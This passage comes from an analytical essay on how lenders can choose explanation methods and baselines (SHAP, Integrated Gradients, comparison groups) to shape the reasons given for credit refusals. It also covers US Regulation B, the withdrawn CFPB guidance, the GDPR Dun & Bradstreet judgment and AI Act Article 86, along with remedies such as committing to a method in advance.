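The last motive is profit. A rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have won them an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. A lender could suggest the change that leads to the interest rate it profits from most.

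These scenarios are hypothetical, and Goethals and colleagues don't document any company doing this. But companies commonly have these incentives, and choosing a method in bad faith would be hard to detect because many practitioners already choose methods by personal preference.

Their main remedy is to take the choice away from providers. Governments would agree on which method to use in which situation, the people affected would have a say, and independent auditors would check models and explanations. Until then, they want regulation to require providers to disclose the method and its settings. They expect disclosure to limit how freely providers can switch, but not to prevent all manipulation. They also want high-stakes decisions to rely more on models simple enough to understand directly.

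### Explanations between adversaries

Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and that a complicated model has no single true reason for the provider to report. Even a provider that uses an approved method can influence the explanation through the method's settings, the model and the reference data.

They support this with small demonstrations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently for each model. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels. In an artificial example with two population groups, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost all the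 attribution from one feature to another.

An outside examiner could check the explanations only if they could run the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run it should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data. This is convincing for a regulator looking for discrimination. It helps a single applicant less, because applicants normally can't run the lender's model.

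Their conclusion also seems too strong for what-if statements. On German Credit, they found more than 100 changes that would reverse the decision for each person, so a lender could pick an inconvenient one. But even that change would win approval if nothing else in the file or the model changed. The applicant could hold the lender to it, whereas an attribution gives no such assurance.

In an early experiment, reported in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed how much an omission can affect trust. They built a model for bail decisions that openly used race and gender. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The explanations were short lists of if–then rules that matched at least 97% of the model's predictions.

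| What participants saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the factors participants wanted | 10% |
| Explanation without race, gender or those factors | 70% |
| Explanation without race and gender, but with those factors | 88% |

Participants wanted previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court as factors. Because other features were correlated with race and gender, the explanations could leave both out and still predict well.

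Only about ten people saw each version, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. In a follow-up, six other participants could explore several explanations of the same model, and only one trusted it. This somewhat supports showing more than one result, although the group was tiny and the tool let people ask specifically about race and gender. The model and explanations are much simpler than those in use in 2026, but it is still true that explanations can be manipulated.

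### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

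The commentary says that lenders may use various methods to select the reasons, and describes two. Both suit a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up, with more points for safer applicants. For each factor, the lender calculates

shortfall = average points of a comparison group − applicant's points

and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. In one method, the comparison group is the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In the other, it is all applicants. A lender may also use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

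Choosing a comparison group sets the baseline. On a scorecard that only adds points, a factor's shortfall against that group is its Shapley value with the sign reversed. If factor i averages Aᵢ points among all applicants and Pᵢ among those who just passed, switching from the second group to the first changes every applicant's shortfall by the same amount, Aᵢ − Pᵢ. If that change is 12 points for income and 3 for missed payments, the switch raises the income shortfall by 9 points relative to the missed-payments shortfall in every refusal. A lender can therefore work out which reasons the switch will make more common before it writes any letters.

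The credit model in the loan example doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method. The baseline still has the same effect. The applicant has a = m = h = 1 and a score of −1, and the lender refuses anyone above −1.5. Suppose the typical files in the two groups are as follows.

| Comparison group | Accounts (a) | Missed payments (m) | Repayment history (h) | Score | Reason for refusal |
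|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1.6 | Missed payments (+0.6) |
| All applicants | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1.76 | Open accounts (+0.76) |

In each row, the applicant differs from the typical file in only one feature. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and removal all attribute the whole difference in score to that feature, so they agree within each row, but the reason changes from one row to the next. Real groups would usually differ in every feature, so the choice of group would change the order of the reasons and sometimes which reasons were listed.

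If the lender gives the first reason, the applicant can check the file for errors but can't undo the missed payments. The second reason is more useful because the applicant could win approval by closing two accounts. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. According to the commentary, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If it wrote only "open accounts", this applicant would have to guess whether to close accounts or open more, and how many.

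Neither group is obviously the right one to compare against. In this example, the comparison with all applicants gives the more useful answer, although a comparison with people who just passed sounds closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. The commentary has no guidance for cases where the two methods give different reasons, and it doesn't require the lender to mention that another acceptable method would have changed the letter.

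Refused applicants may already receive two lists. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB says this list can't replace the reasons for refusal. The two lists can differ because one explains the score and the other explains the decision, so a difference between them doesn't show that attribution methods disagree.

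### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB once told lenders, in *Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they could not excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that their technology was too complicated to understand. In an endnote, it added that explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that, under a second circular, lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms if those reasons did not fit the case.

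The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center also lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn.

The duty to give accurate reasons still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Lenders lost an official statement of how the duty applies to complex models, and the bureau said it would give low priority to enforcement against those who departed from the old guidance. Even the endnote on validation would not have settled the disagreement in the loan example, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both exact there.

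Regulation B is also changing. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued the bureau on 29 October 2026 for removing or narrowing three of the regulation's protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal targeted the rules on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying and on special-purpose credit programmes, but left the section on reasons for refusal unchanged.

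### Explanation duties in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues thought it was unclear what this right required and expected the Court of Justice of the European Union to decide.

The Court answered part of the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A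 company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a what-if calculation, like the one used to show the loan applicant how many accounts to close.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. People can ask for an explanation if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law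 doesn't already provide the same right. It was to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

Neither Article 86 nor the judgment requires a lender to disclose that attribution methods disagree, and neither prescribes a method or a baseline. An applicant could still argue that one convenient attribution, given without its baseline, is not a meaningful explanation. The judgment gives that argument some support, because it requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and an attribution depends partly on assumptions that played no role in the decision.

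### The four displays when the chooser is self-interested

A self-interested lender has the most freedom when it reports only one method. In the loan example, the lender can say that open accounts raised the risk or lowered it, and defend either answer with a respectable method. A clearly worded question limits this freedom, but only if someone other than the lender chooses the question.

An average is less neutral than it looks, because the lender chooses the methods that go into it. The four unscaled attributions for accounts average +1, but leaving out gradient times input changes the average to (0.5 − 0.5 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. If the lender scales the attributions first, leaving out that method still reverses the sign, from +0.05 to −0.02. A bar from the lowest to the highest result gives better protection, since it crosses zero in all these cases. The lender can shorten the bar by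 leaving out methods, but not by adding them.

A consensus display risks leaving out important features. If it shows only features whose sign all the methods agree on, a lender can keep race off it by adding one method that gives race the opposite sign. Hiding disputed features may also conflict with the American rule against leaving out principal reasons. Accounts raised the loan applicant's risk almost as much as missed payments did under gradient times input, but lowered it under removal, so it isn't clear whether the rule would require the lender to mention them. Marking accounts as disputed avoids having to decide.

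Side-by-side results are the hardest to bias without the applicant noticing, because the applicant can see where the methods conflict and ask about it. Goethals and colleagues accept that several explanations can help a loan applicant who sees them all. But a lender can still choose related methods that are bound to agree, or show so many columns that nobody reads them.

All four displays can also hide the effect of the comparison group used as the baseline. The two groups in the American rules led to different reasons for the same refusal, but with either group, the three methods that use a baseline agreed perfectly. An average would have had no spread, a consensus display would have dropped nothing, and side-by-side columns would have matched. A lender that can choose the baseline can therefore produce agreement on the reason it prefers. Any display for an applicant should name the comparison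 group, and a side-by-side display could give each group its own columns.

### Fixing the method in advance

If a lender has to commit to a method before it sees any results, it can't tailor the explanation to each applicant. Its letters become comparable, and an auditor can recalculate the reasons in them. The commitment has to cover the baseline, scaling, software version and number of reasons as well as the method. It also has to fix the random seed or require enough random samples that the sign of each attribution stops changing. Otherwise the lender could rerun the software until the attribution for accounts came out positive.

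A lender that tries several methods on past refusals before registering one can still pick the baseline that keeps an awkward factor off most letters. This works because, on a scorecard, changing the baseline shifts each factor's attribution by the same amount for every applicant. A regulator could prevent this by setting the method and the comparison group itself. A weaker rule would require lenders to register their choice before they calculate any attributions.

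A fixed method can still be wrong for some of the people who receive its results. An official list would therefore have to match methods to questions, as Goethals and colleagues propose, instead of naming one method for everything. The list also couldn't stop a lender from choosing, among several equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient explanations. To detect that, auditors would have to test the decisions directly.

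For applicants who want to know what to change, a regulator could require every refusal letter to state which changes would have led to approval. The lender would run the model to find them. Two lenders with the same model would then have to give this applicant the same answer, two to seven fewer accounts, whichever attribution method they preferred. The regulator would also have to specify which features count as changeable, or a lender could avoid giving that answer by leaving accounts off the list.
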